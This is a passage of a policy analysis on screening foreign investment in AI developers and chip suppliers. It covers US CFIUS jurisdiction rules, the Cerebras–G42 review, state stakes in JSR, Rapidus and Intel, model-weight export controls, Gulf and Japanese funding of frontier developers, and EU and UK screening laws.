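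American officials had reason to look closely at G42 because it used to have close ties with the Chinese technology company Huawei. G42 had to cut those ties and sign a security agreement with the American government before Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion in it in 2024, according to AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025).

Cerebras and G42 voluntarily told CFIUS about the planned share purchase. They later changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares and argued that CFIUS no longer needed to review it. In September 2024 they asked to withdraw their filing, as NBC Miami and AGBI reported. The matter was still open in March 2025, and Cerebras had to postpone its stock market listing.

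On 31 March 2025 Cerebras said it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). It is unclear whether the committee asked for anything in return or accepted that the purchase was harmless.

Removing the votes probably made little difference to G42's influence. A holder of about 5% can rarely decide a shareholder vote, and a customer that provides most of a company's revenue has influence without voting rights. What G42 could learn about the technology matters more, and that depends on its contracts as both an investor and a customer.

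Reports conflict on whether G42 still owns a stake in Cerebras. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported that Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor by December 2025. But Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* (2026) reported that G42 held 1%, which it had bought for $40 million in 2021. If that is right, G42 either never completed the larger purchase or has since disposed of those shares. Cerebras finally listed in May 2026 and raised $5.55 billion.

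Its sales still depended heavily on Abu Dhabi. The company's listing prospectus gives these figures:

| Share of Cerebras' revenue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 85% | 24% |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, Abu Dhabi | Not given | 62% |

Cerebras treats the two customers as related to each other under accounting rules. Together they provided about $439 million in 2025, or 86% of its revenue. That is more than the $335 million G42 had agreed to invest.

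Export controls cover part of this relationship. Cerebras needs American licences to send its systems to the United Arab Emirates, and these require Cerebras and its customers to take strict security measures against diversion and misuse. The government can revoke a licence if they fail to comply, even after Cerebras has built the machines. These controls address the risk of China gaining access to the chips more directly than a limit on shares would, but they don't address the pressure that a dominant customer can put on its supplier.

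Cerebras' contract with OpenAI, which Cerebras values at more than $20 billion, bars the chip company from selling certain products and services to some of OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion, which Cerebras may have to repay immediately if the contract ends early. This raises no question of foreign control because OpenAI is American, but a foreign customer could seek similar terms, and a review limited to shareholdings would miss them.

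### Suppliers that nobody can buy

A foreign takeover is not a realistic threat to the most important companies in the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are too expensive for almost any buyer, and their governments would be very unlikely to allow a sale.

Other suppliers are too closely held for a foreign investor to gain control by buying shares on the market. The German company Carl Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's lithography machines, belongs to a foundation. Anyone can now buy Cerebras' listed shares, but a separate class of shares with 20 votes each carried about 99% of the voting power immediately after the listing, so a foreign investor could have bought every share on offer without gaining control.

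Takeover screening therefore matters most for smaller companies, such as start-ups, single factories like Newport, and specialist makers of parts and materials. Japan has many of these specialists, and some are listed and small enough for a private equity fund to buy. This makes screening more useful to Japan than to a country whose only important chip company was the size of TSMC.

But the most serious dependence in this industry comes from ordinary purchases. An AI developer that trains its models on Nvidia chips made by TSMC relies on both companies even if neither has invested in it. If TSMC stopped deliveries, the developer's government would have no investment to review. Moran's test would identify the danger, but the government would need another remedy, such as stockpiles or subsidies for a second producer.

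### When the state becomes a shareholder

Governments have also started buying chip companies themselves. Three recent examples involve quite different amounts of control:

- JSR is one of the world's largest makers of photoresist. Japan Investment Corporation, a state-backed fund, took it over in 2024 for about ¥900 billion and removed it from the stock market.
- Rapidus is a new Japanese foundry that plans to mass-produce advanced chips from 2027. In late 2025 the government planned to bring its total support to about ¥2.9 trillion by March 2028, including at least ¥250 billion for shares. The plan also gave the state a golden share.
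- Intel is the largest American company that both designs and manufactures processors. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion, mostly using grants it had already promised. It received no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business.

A state owner can act without waiting for a foreign bid. If the Dutch government had held a golden share in Nexperia with a veto over technology transfers, it could have blocked the transfer without an emergency law. Full ownership, as at JSR, also rules out an unwanted buyer for as long as the state keeps the company. The American stake in Intel gives much weaker protection because it does not prevent a foreign purchase of the remaining shares. CFIUS would therefore still matter, though the government's option to buy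 more shares may discourage Intel from selling its factories.

State ownership costs more than screening, which requires little beyond officials' time. Rapidus needs trillions of yen and may still fail to find enough customers. A government that owns a company may also be tempted to protect it from competitors. State ownership can also be temporary. Japan Investment Corporation intends to return JSR to the stock market eventually, and foreign investors could then buy its shares again, so Japan would have to rely on screening.

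Even a company with strong state backing may depend on foreign suppliers. Rapidus is developing its production process with IBM and uses lithography machines from ASML. Although the Japanese government can block a foreign buyer from investing in Rapidus, it cannot make ASML service the machines.

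## Foreign capital in American AI developers and the US screening committee

Cerebras and G42 had a plausible case that non-voting shares needed no review, because CFIUS's power over a minority investment depends mostly on what the investor can learn or decide inside the company, and much less on the size of the stake. A foreign fund can invest a billion dollars in an American AI developer without CFIUS having the power to review the purchase, while a fund with a 1% stake and an observer at board meetings may be open to review.

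Frontier developers have taken a lot of foreign money since 2024. Their investors include the Japanese technology group SoftBank and state-owned funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore.

### When a minority investor has control

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business, whatever its industry. The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR) defines control as the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not the holder uses it. That power can come from votes, board seats, a contract or a special share like the one the American government holds in US Steel.

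Important matters include selling major assets, closing a research facility, approving the budget and dismissing senior managers. They also include the company's policy on confidential technical information, which at an AI developer would presumably cover who can access the model weights.

The regulations set no minimum stake for control. Their examples show how little the percentage matters:

| Foreign investor's stake | Rights that come with it | Control? |
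|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20% | A binding promise to stay passive, and a veto over contracts with majority investors | No |

The standard protections include the right to buy more shares in later funding rounds so that the investor's percentage doesn't shrink. An investor can therefore keep its share of a fast-growing AI developer for years without gaining control in the legal sense. A separate rule exempts purchases of 10% or less from the control test if the investor is purely passive.

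When a company has several foreign investors, CFIUS considers whether they act together and whether they belong to the same government. This could matter for Abu Dhabi and Singapore, which each invest in AI through more than one state-owned company.

### Three rights that bring in smaller stakes

Congress widened CFIUS's power in 2018 to cover some investments that fall short of control. The target must be a "TID U.S. business", which stands for technology, infrastructure and data. According to the text of the regulations on FindLaw, a company qualifies if it does one of these things:

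- it makes, designs, tests or develops a critical technology;
- it performs certain listed functions for critical infrastructure;
- it keeps or collects sensitive personal data about American citizens.

The investment must also give the foreign investor at least one of the three rights in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*:

1. access to important technical information that is not public;
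2. a board seat, an observer at board meetings, or the right to nominate someone for either;
3. a say in substantive decisions about the critical technology, infrastructure or personal data, beyond voting its shares.

Any one of these rights is enough for CFIUS to review an investment, however small the stake. In an example from the regulations, CFIUS can review a foreign company's purchase of 4% of a manufacturer of critical technology because the buyer gains the right to send an observer to board meetings.

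The exemption for some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom covers these smaller stakes, but not purchases that give the investor control. SoftBank cannot use it, even though Japan is a close American ally. The state funds of Singapore and the Gulf cannot use it either.

A second exception covers investment funds. Many foreign institutions invest through American venture capital funds as limited partners, who supply money but don't manage it. Under eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, a foreign limited partner can even sit on the fund's advisory board without bringing the investment under review, provided the fund's manager is not foreign. The limited partner must also have no power over investment decisions or the manager's job, and must not receive any of the three rights.

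The exception covers only passive limited partners. If a limited partner starts to receive the target's secret technical information, CFIUS treats that partner's indirect stake as a separate investment.

### When the investor has to file

Most filings are voluntary, but eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires one in two situations, at least 30 days before the deal closes.

The first is a large purchase by a state-backed investor. The regulations define a substantial interest so that the investor must be buying at least 25% of the voting rights in a TID business, and a foreign government must hold at least 49% of the investor. Few state funds are likely to reach 25% of a frontier developer at current valuations.

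The second situation concerns critical technology. The parties must file if the target would need an American export licence to send its technology to the investor and the investor is getting control or one of the three rights, however small its stake. Most of the exceptions that would let a company export without a licence do not remove the duty to file.

The filing requirement also depends on who owns the investor. In one of the regulations' examples, a company from a country that needs no licence buys an American manufacturer. The parties still have to file because a citizen of a country that does need one owns 25% of the buyer.

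### Model weights on and off the control list

The second filing rule applies to an AI developer only if it has a critical technology. eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* refers to other lists and does not mention AI. Those lists cover weapons, nuclear equipment, dangerous biological agents and certain items on the Commerce Control List, the main American list of civilian and dual-use goods and technologies under export control. The section also includes "emerging and foundational technologies" that the Commerce Department controls under a 2018 law.

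CFIUS's reach therefore changes when Commerce changes its lists. For AI models, it has changed twice in two years.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced models. It was the first control of its kind on model weights. The threshold for models was 10^26 calculations in training. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule excluded models whose weights were already widely available and closed models less powerful than the best of those open ones. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights to most destinations without a licence.

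Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. But it did not formally rescind the rule for another eighteen months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule remained legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their deals against it, because the government has five years to bring a case.

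On 19 November 2026, Commerce finally removed the control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the entry for model weights is gone.

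The long delay complicated investment screening, because the definition of critical technologies covers items on the Commerce Control List even if officials have decided not to enforce their entries. A developer with a closed model above the threshold was therefore arguably a critical technology company from January 2025 to November 2026. A Japanese or Emirati investor who took a board seat in that period may have had to file with CFIUS, even though Commerce was not requiring licences to export the weights. It is unclear whether CFIUS read the rules this way.

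Under the regulations, whether a technology counts as critical depends on the rules in force at an early fixed point, such as the signing of a binding agreement. If Commerce put model weights back on the list next year, the change would not require investors who had already signed to file, though CFIUS might still be able to review their deals.

### Eighteen days in June

Commerce can also control a model without changing the list. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

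Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the government soon let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and that the ban had affected the National Security Agency, an American spy agency. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

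The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called two parts of the directive new. Commerce treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled item, apparently for the first time, and it regarded giving someone access to a model as an export.

The directive probably did not make Anthropic a critical technology company, because Commerce instructed one developer rather than adding an entry to the Commerce Control List. But it shows how much more directly export control can work than investment screening. While the directive was in force, a foreign investor needed a licence to use the models, whether it owned 10% of Anthropic or none of it. CFIUS could have spent three months reviewing a share purchase without affecting anyone's access.

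### How CFIUS can reach a developer now

Even with model weights off the list, CFIUS can review any purchase that gives a foreign buyer control of an American developer. To review a smaller stake, it needs another reason to classify the developer as a TID business.

Some developers probably have other critical technologies. Export controls can cover designs for advanced chips and certain encryption software, which is common in the computer industry. Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026) notes that the definition of critical technologies covers much ordinary commercial activity. But the rules waive the mandatory filing for products that qualify for the main encryption exception. A developer whose only controlled technology was standard encryption could therefore fall under CFIUS's jurisdiction without its investors having to file.

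xAI is a clearer case. The rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and paid in shares, so xAI's foreign investors became shareholders in a company whose rockets are subject to strict export controls. In the regulations' own example of a covered investment, the critical technology belongs to a subsidiary of the company in which the foreigner invests.

Personal data may be the most dependable basis for the committee's jurisdiction over investments in developers with large consumer services. The regulations treat several kinds of identifiable data, including health information, as sensitive, generally once a company has held such data on more than a million people within a year. Users often tell AI assistants about their illnesses. The category for private messages fits less well because it covers products that people use mainly to communicate with each other.

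Relying on personal data leaves a gap, however. The first of the three rights is access to secret technical information, which the regulations define as information about critical infrastructure or needed to make a critical technology. If a developer is a TID business only because of its users' data, its training methods don't count as such information. If a foreign investor negotiated monthly briefings on those methods but took no board seat or observer, CFIUS might have no power to review the investment, even though the investor could learn what a rival developer would most want to know.

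The infrastructure route is less promising because it depends on a detailed list of functions in an appendix. The list does not include training a general-purpose model, though a developer that also ran certain networks might qualify.

### A sovereign fund buys 3%

Suppose a Gulf state's sovereign fund buys 3% of a frontier developer in California. Millions of Americans discuss their health with the developer's AI, but the developer has no critical technology.

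If the fund gets only shares, it can vote its 3% and receive any accounts the company sends its shareholders, but it has neither control nor any of the three rights. CFIUS therefore cannot review the purchase, even if it cost several billion dollars.

A year later the developer needs more money. The fund provides some and asks for a board observer seat and quarterly technical briefings. The observer seat gives CFIUS jurisdiction over the investment. The fund still doesn't have to file, because its stake is far below 25% and the developer has nothing that needs an export licence. Filing would probably be wise, though, because a cleared deal normally gets a "safe harbor", a promise that the government will not reopen it unless the parties misled officials or broke the conditions of the clearance.

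| What the fund gets with its 3% | Can CFIUS review it? | If Commerce listed the developer's weights again |
|---|---|---|
| Shares only | No | Still no |
| Technical briefings only | Probably not | Yes, and the fund would probably have to file |
| An observer at board meetings | Yes, but filing is voluntary | Yes, and the fund would probably have to file |
| A veto over dismissing the chief executive | Probably yes, as a purchase of control | Yes, and the fund would probably have to file |

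The last column assumes that the fund's country would need a licence for the weights.

An unlisted Japanese developer in a designated sector would have more protection at the start, because even a passive state-owned fund has to file in Japan before it buys. In the United States, the fund can buy first and seek influence later, though CFIUS may then review the investment. American law offers more protection once the investor has gained a position inside the company, because the government can still act years later.

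### What foreign investors own

SoftBank is probably the largest foreign investor in a frontier developer. In March 2025 it agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, with $30 billion of its own money and the rest from co-investors. It completed the investment in December and said its stake was about 11%. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion, which it expected to raise its stake to about 13%.

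The state funds usually invest alongside many other investors, and developers rarely announce how much each one pays. MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company whose founding partners include G42, formerly Cerebras' main customer. Singapore's government owns GIC and Temasek.

| Developer | Foreign investors | Date | Size of the whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX, SoftBank | October 2024 | $6.6 billion |
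| OpenAI | SoftBank | March 2025 | $40 billion |
| xAI | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | December 2024 | $6 billion |
| xAI | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | January 2026 | $20 billion |
| Anthropic | GIC, Qatar Investment Authority | September 2025 | $13 billion |
| Anthropic | GIC, MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Temasek | February 2026 | $30 billion |

The table lists selected rounds, each of which also included American investors. GIC was one of two lead investors in Anthropic's February 2026 round, and MGX was one of several co-leads. A lead investor usually negotiates the round's terms but does not necessarily get a board seat.

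Earlier, in 2024, an Abu Dhabi state company had agreed to pay about $500 million for Anthropic shares that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling. According to press reports at the time, the shares carried no voting rights, and Anthropic had ruled out selling to Saudi Arabia on national security grounds. Anthropic was in effect screening its own investors, and it distinguished between the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which the regulations treat alike.

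Developers publish little about their investors' rights. Their funding announcements list the funds and the total raised, but not which funds can send an observer to the board or ask for technical briefings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of these investments CFIUS has the power to review.

### What the record of reviews can show

The law requires the president to announce any prohibition, and none has been announced for these investments. But CFIUS must by law keep filings confidential, even the existence of a filing, with limited exceptions. It may have cleared some of the investments in the table, imposed conditions on others and had no power over the rest. The public learned about the Cerebras review because Cerebras was preparing to list its shares and had to tell investors about the risk.

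According to its annual statistics, CFIUS received 347 filings in 2025, of which 207 were notices and 140 were declarations. A notice is a full filing that starts a 45-day review, often followed by a 45-day investigation. A declaration is a short form that CFIUS must answer within 30 days, though it may respond by requesting a full notice.

CFIUS cleared 66% of declarations in 2025, down from 78% the year before, and asked for a notice in 26% of cases. About 55% of notices led to an investigation. According to Paul, Weiss, investigated cases took 83 days on average, excluding more than 120 days when government shutdowns paused review deadlines. Japan's average of about nine working days covers many more routine filings, so comparing the two averages is a poor measure of which government works faster.

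Allied and partner countries account for much of CFIUS's caseload. Chinese investors filed the most notices, 33, followed by investors from Japan with 23 and the United Arab Emirates with 18, according to Mayer Brown (2026). But Chinese investors withdrew and refiled more often. If each deal is counted only once, Japan, the Emirates and Canada account for the most deals. Japanese investors made 20 of the 166 deals CFIUS reviewed that involved critical technology companies, and Chinese investors made eight.

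Semiconductors and other electronic components accounted for 17 notices, up from four in 2024. Some of these companies may supply the AI industry, but the published categories are too broad to show how many.

CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody filed. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. The law firm Covington has seen many such inquiries about investors from allied countries. CFIUS can easily find investments in frontier developers because the companies announce them, but it is harder to find out whether an investor has rights that bring the deal under its jurisdiction.

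### A faster lane for known investors

The Trump administration wants more investment from allied and partner countries, and in its America First Investment Policy of February 2025 it directed CFIUS to create a fast track for investors from those countries. The Treasury responded with the Known Investor Pilot Program, in which investors supply detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file. In 2026 the Treasury proposed a Known Investor Program that could simplify filing for investors who often come before CFIUS, according to the Congressional Research Service.

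The program could suit large investors such as SoftBank or GIC, which buy into many American companies. It exempts no one from review, and officials must still examine the target of each investment. Covington calls the pilot's results mixed. Taking part requires a lot of time and information, and the firm has not yet seen reviews become noticeably faster or more predictable.

Changes at the Justice Department may have made more difference. It usually leads reviews of companies with a lot of sensitive personal data, and Covington finds that the department now insists on conditions less often when nobody in the deal has close ties to China or another country of concern. In fiscal 2025 the department obtained conditions in 14% of the cases it led, less than half its average over the previous five years. This matters for AI because personal data may be the main reason that CFIUS can review a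 minority stake in a developer. A fund from an allied country that takes an observer seat might now be cleared without promising much.

The August 2026 *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* announced that the administration would work with Congress to expand CFIUS's jurisdiction over critical technology. It also told CFIUS to consider whether a deal would help or harm American leadership in technology. If the expansion covered frontier models directly, technical briefings given to an investor would count toward CFIUS's jurisdiction whether or not the model weights were on Commerce's own list.

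### Is passive allied money harmless?

The first argument for accepting foreign capital is that frontier developers need so much money. They raise tens of billions of dollars at a time, which few investors anywhere can provide. If the government kept out funds from allied countries, developers would have to grow more slowly or depend even more on the American companies that sell them chips and cloud services, which already have considerable influence over them.

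A passive stake also poses little risk under Moran's three tests for harm. The investor learns no secrets, cannot interrupt any service, and cannot spy on customers because it has no access to the developer's systems. It cannot take its money back once the developer has spent it on chips, and it loses along with everyone else if the developer fails.

The opposing argument is that a developer that expects to need another $30 billion next year has a reason to please whoever might provide it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged this problem in a message to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025. He thought the implied promise of money in later rounds could give Gulf investors a kind of soft power, but still favoured seeking purely financial investment from them. MGX helped lead Anthropic's funding round seven months later.

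SoftBank's investment in OpenAI shows that a large investor can ask for a change in corporate structure without special voting rights. Its 2025 agreement allowed it to cut the total investment from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. This is only moderate evidence of foreign influence, since OpenAI's managers wanted to restructure anyway and earlier investors had set a similar condition. But the possible loss of $20 billion was a strong incentive to finish on time, and the restructuring concerned who would ultimately govern the company.

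SoftBank's condition that OpenAI reorganise or accept less money probably does not amount to control under the regulations. The regulations list reorganising a company among the important matters, but OpenAI could have refused and taken the smaller sum. SoftBank's stake has passed the 10% limit for the passive investment rule, but this means only that CFIUS would have to look at SoftBank's actual powers.

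Some investors also have other business with the developer. SoftBank and MGX are partners in Stargate, OpenAI's project to build data centres, and SoftBank agreed in 2025 to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products. A developer that displeased such an investor could lose funding, computing capacity and a large customer at once. CFIUS can consider contracts when it decides whether an investor has control, but dependence on a business partner is not one of the three rights.

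How much this should worry the government depends on how easily the developer could replace the investor. Moran applies much the same test to suppliers. Anthropic's February 2026 round had many participants, and losing any one state fund would probably have been manageable. SoftBank, a private Japanese company, supplied three-quarters of OpenAI's 2025 round. By this measure, SoftBank has the strongest foreign position in an American frontier developer, but a reviewer who sorted investors only by nationality would probably put it among the safest.

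## Laws that name artificial intelligence as a screened sector: the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union and the United Kingdom both name artificial intelligence in their screening laws. Japan's list has no entry for AI, and American screening covers an AI developer mainly because of something else it has, such as health data or controlled encryption. The EU defines the sector mainly by the kind of model a company works on, while the UK defines it by what the AI is for.

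### The European minimum list

From 17 January 2028, Regulation 2026/1386 will require every member state to screen foreign investments in a common list of sectors before the deals close. States may add sectors and set their own voting thresholds, but they may not omit any sector on the list. The European Union adopted the list partly because some states had no screening law, so a buyer that other states distrusted could enter the single market through them.

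The list covers almost the whole chip industry: design, design software, fabrication, packaging, testing, manufacturing equipment and its core components, and materials, including wafers and rare gases. It sets no minimum level of sophistication, so it covers the simple power chips that Nexperia makes as well as AI processors.

The AI entry is narrower. It covers companies that research or develop technology for either of these:

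- general-purpose AI models, or systems based on them, "suitable for the development of space or defence application";
- "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk within the meaning of Article 51" of the AI Act, or systems based on them.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI safety, treats a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American AI Diffusion Rule. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as the model's test results and number of business users.

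The EU regulation covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a frontier developer established in the EU will almost certainly need clearance before it sells a foreign investor any real influence.

The defence entry is harder to interpret. If the words about space and defence describe only the systems, the entry covers every general-purpose model, and the separate mention of models with systemic risk is redundant. The words therefore probably describe the models too, but that may not narrow the entry much. A good general-purpose model can write software, interpret satellite pictures and summarise intercepted messages, so its developer would struggle to show that it was unsuitable for defence work.

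Both entries also cover systems based on the models. Read literally, the entries include a start-up in Lisbon that builds a legal assistant on an American developer's frontier model, although a buyer would learn nothing about how to train such a model. States must publish guidance on the scope of their rules, and they may use it to exclude companies like this one.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The screening regulation covers research as well as development, which suggests that it is meant to include work in progress. But a laboratory that has released nothing and keeps its best model for internal use could argue that it has no general-purpose model in the legal sense.

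Only the EU's legislature can change which technologies require clearance, so the Commission cannot correct the AI entry by itself. It can update a separate list of technologies that reviewers consider when they assess risk. It can also change the compute threshold in the AI Act, which would presumably change the scope of screening, much as changes to the Commerce Department's lists change CFIUS's reach.

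### European subsidiaries and national decisions

In the building-materials case that Hungary lost at the European Court of Justice, the buyer was a Hungarian company with a parent outside the EU, and the 2019 regulation did not cover its purchase.

The new regulation treats a subsidiary's purchase as if its foreign parent were investing directly. The reasoning is that the risk comes from the laws and government the parent must obey, which stay the same even if the subsidiary is registered in the Netherlands or Ireland. Nexperia's purchase of the chip start-up Nowi, which Dutch officials found they could not review, would need clearance under these rules.

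The rules do not apply to European companies that no foreigner controls, or to reorganisations within a corporate group unless they add a company from a country not previously in the ownership chain. A state that blocks a purchase by a subsidiary must still follow the EU's rules on free movement and show a threat serious enough to pass the test Hungary failed.

Member states make the final decisions because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each state. Other member states can send comments, and the Commission can issue opinions. The host state must meet with them if they ask, and must explain any disagreement within seven days of its decision taking effect. The law firm A&O Shearman expects substantial differences between national systems to remain (*EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul*, 2026).

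Leaving the decision to the host state alone is a weakness when the investment is in an AI developer. That state gains most of the jobs and capital the investor brings, but all 27 EU member states could suffer if the foreign owner copied the developer's model weights.

### A foreign bid for Mistral

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the EU's best-known developer of general-purpose models. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML invested €1.3 billion of this and became the largest outside shareholder, with a stake of about 11% and a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. Mistral's other investors included the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia, and American venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed.

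Suppose an American cloud company bids for all of Mistral in 2028. Mistral probably fits both parts of the AI entry, because outside estimates put the training of its larger models above 10^25 calculations and it has worked with the German defence company Helsing on AI for military use. The bidder would have to file in France and wait while officials took up to 45 days for a first review, after which they could open a longer investigation.

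Whether other governments get a formal say depends partly on the bidder. If a foreign state controlled the bidder, France would have to notify the Commission and the other member states within 15 days of the filing. If the bidder were a private American company, France would normally have to notify them only if it opened an investigation, and only if Mistral had a subsidiary elsewhere in the EU or took part in certain EU programmes. The Commission can also comment on deals it has not been notified of, and it would be very unlikely to miss a bid for Mistral.

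France could approve the purchase with mitigation measures. The regulation's examples include limits on access to sensitive technology, guaranteed supply to a particular customer and storage of data within the Union. France could prohibit the purchase only if nothing else would adequately address the risk.

A promise to keep supplying the French armed forces would be fairly easy to check. A limit on access to technology would raise the same difficulty as at Makino, because the models and the people who make them are the main reason to buy the company.

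It is less certain that the regulation covers smaller stakes. Its examples of how an investor can gain material influence without control do not include technical briefings, so a fund that bought 3% of Mistral and received monthly briefings on its training methods might fall outside the European minimum, though French law could go further.

ASML's stake does not count as foreign, because ASML is Dutch and no outsider controls it. If ASML sold its 11% stake, along with the committee seat, to an American or Emirati investor, France would have to consider whether the buyer had gained material influence.

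Until 2028, France will decide such cases under its own law, without the minimum set by the new European regulation. French law already requires approval for many investments in AI research by non-European investors. The regulation will not apply to investments that close before it takes effect.

### Britain's three uses

The British law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, took effect in January 2022. It applies to British as well as foreign investors, as Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Act* explains, so officials don't have to establish whether a buyer is really foreign before they can act. British acquirers took part in 52% of the deals that the government called in for detailed scrutiny in 2025–26, Chinese acquirers in 30% and American ones in 23%, according to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*. (One deal can involve several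 countries. RUSI is a British defence think tank.)

Buyers must notify the government and wait for approval before their stake in a company in one of 17 sectors passes 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%. Such a deal is legally void if it closes without approval. The minister in charge can also call in other deals for review, including those that give a buyer material influence with a smaller stake. The minister can do so for up to five years after closing, but must act within six months of learning about the deal.

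After a review, the government can impose conditions on a deal, block it or undo it, as it did with the acquisition of Newport Wafer Fab. However, the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) reports that 95.6% of the notifications the government reviewed in 2025–26 needed no further action.

AI is one of the 17 sectors. Under the UK government's *Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence*, a company belongs to it if it researches AI, or develops or produces things that use AI, for at least one of three purposes:

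1. identifying or tracking objects, people or events;
2. advanced robotics;
3. cyber security.

The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities)* (2021) also requires a qualifying company to do this work in the United Kingdom. A foreign developer with a London sales office but all its researchers in California would not qualify.

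The definition does not mention general-purpose models, so a general-purpose developer is in the sector only if some of its work serves a listed purpose. A small company that makes a tool for finding software flaws is clearly covered, while a company with a far more capable model might not be if its customers use it to draft documents and write ordinary programs. Most frontier developers probably do enough security work to qualify, but their duty to file would then depend on one part of the business, which they could move abroad.

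### The planned British revision

The government proposed a new definition in July 2025. *Navigating the proposed NSIA reforms* (Nathdwarawala, 2025) quotes a draft centred on "artificial intelligence systems", in wording close to the AI Act's. The draft would drop companies that merely use consumer AI for internal tasks. It would add companies whose work developing AI systems creates or improves AI capabilities, speeds up computation or produces technology unavailable to consumers.

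The UK government received 25 responses on AI. Some respondents thought the draft still covered too much routine business, and some wanted a threshold for computing power. In its formal reply, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the government promised to cover only companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. It also plans to exclude companies that use AI licensed from others, as well as routine modifications and tests. The changes it announced do not include a compute threshold.

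This approach would almost certainly cover a general-purpose developer, because training a new model creates AI capabilities regardless of how customers later use them. It would probably not cover the Lisbon start-up with its legal assistant, if the start-up were British and did not modify the underlying model too much.

The planned rules would also cover some AI testing, and respondents suggested limiting this to sensitive work such as security tests of frontier models. There is good reason to include testing companies, because a firm that examines unreleased models may know as much about their weaknesses as the developer does and would probably cost far less to buy.

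The effect on the caseload would be small. The government expected its original proposal to reduce compulsory AI filings by one to ten a year, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. In late September 2026 the revision still needed secondary legislation, according to RUSI. The three uses apply until it takes effect.

### Code, designs and a licence from Manchester

A foreign buyer can get a developer's technology by buying or licensing its code instead of buying the company. The European Union's minimum screening requirements do not cover such a deal, because they apply only to investments that give a foreign investor a lasting role in a company.

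The British Act also covers assets, including land, equipment, and information and techniques with economic value, such as trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms and designs. A buyer gains control of an asset by acquiring the right to use it or to direct how others use it, so a licence can be enough. Parties don't have to notify the government of asset deals. The government relies on voluntary filings and on its power to call deals in for review.

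The first deal that the government prohibited under the Act was a licence for two vision sensors, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, that the University of Manchester had developed. An ordinary camera sends each picture to a separate processor. In these sensors, every pixel has its own small processor, so the sensor can analyse a scene itself and send on only the result. This saves time and power, which could be valuable in a small drone or robot.

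The university planned to license the technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which could have developed, manufactured and sold products based on it. On 20 July 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then the business secretary, blocked the licence. He found that the technology had civilian and military uses and could help build capabilities that might threaten British security.

The deal would have transferred no shares, and the university would have kept everything it had, so a law that covered only investments in companies would not have covered it. The order withheld the legal right to use the designs, along with any unpublished details and help that the licence would have brought. It could not make the technology secret, because researchers had been publishing papers about the sensors for years.

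Asset deals remain important. The only deal the government prohibited in 2025–26 was a planned transfer of assets from Versarien, a British graphene company, to a joint venture with a Chinese partner.

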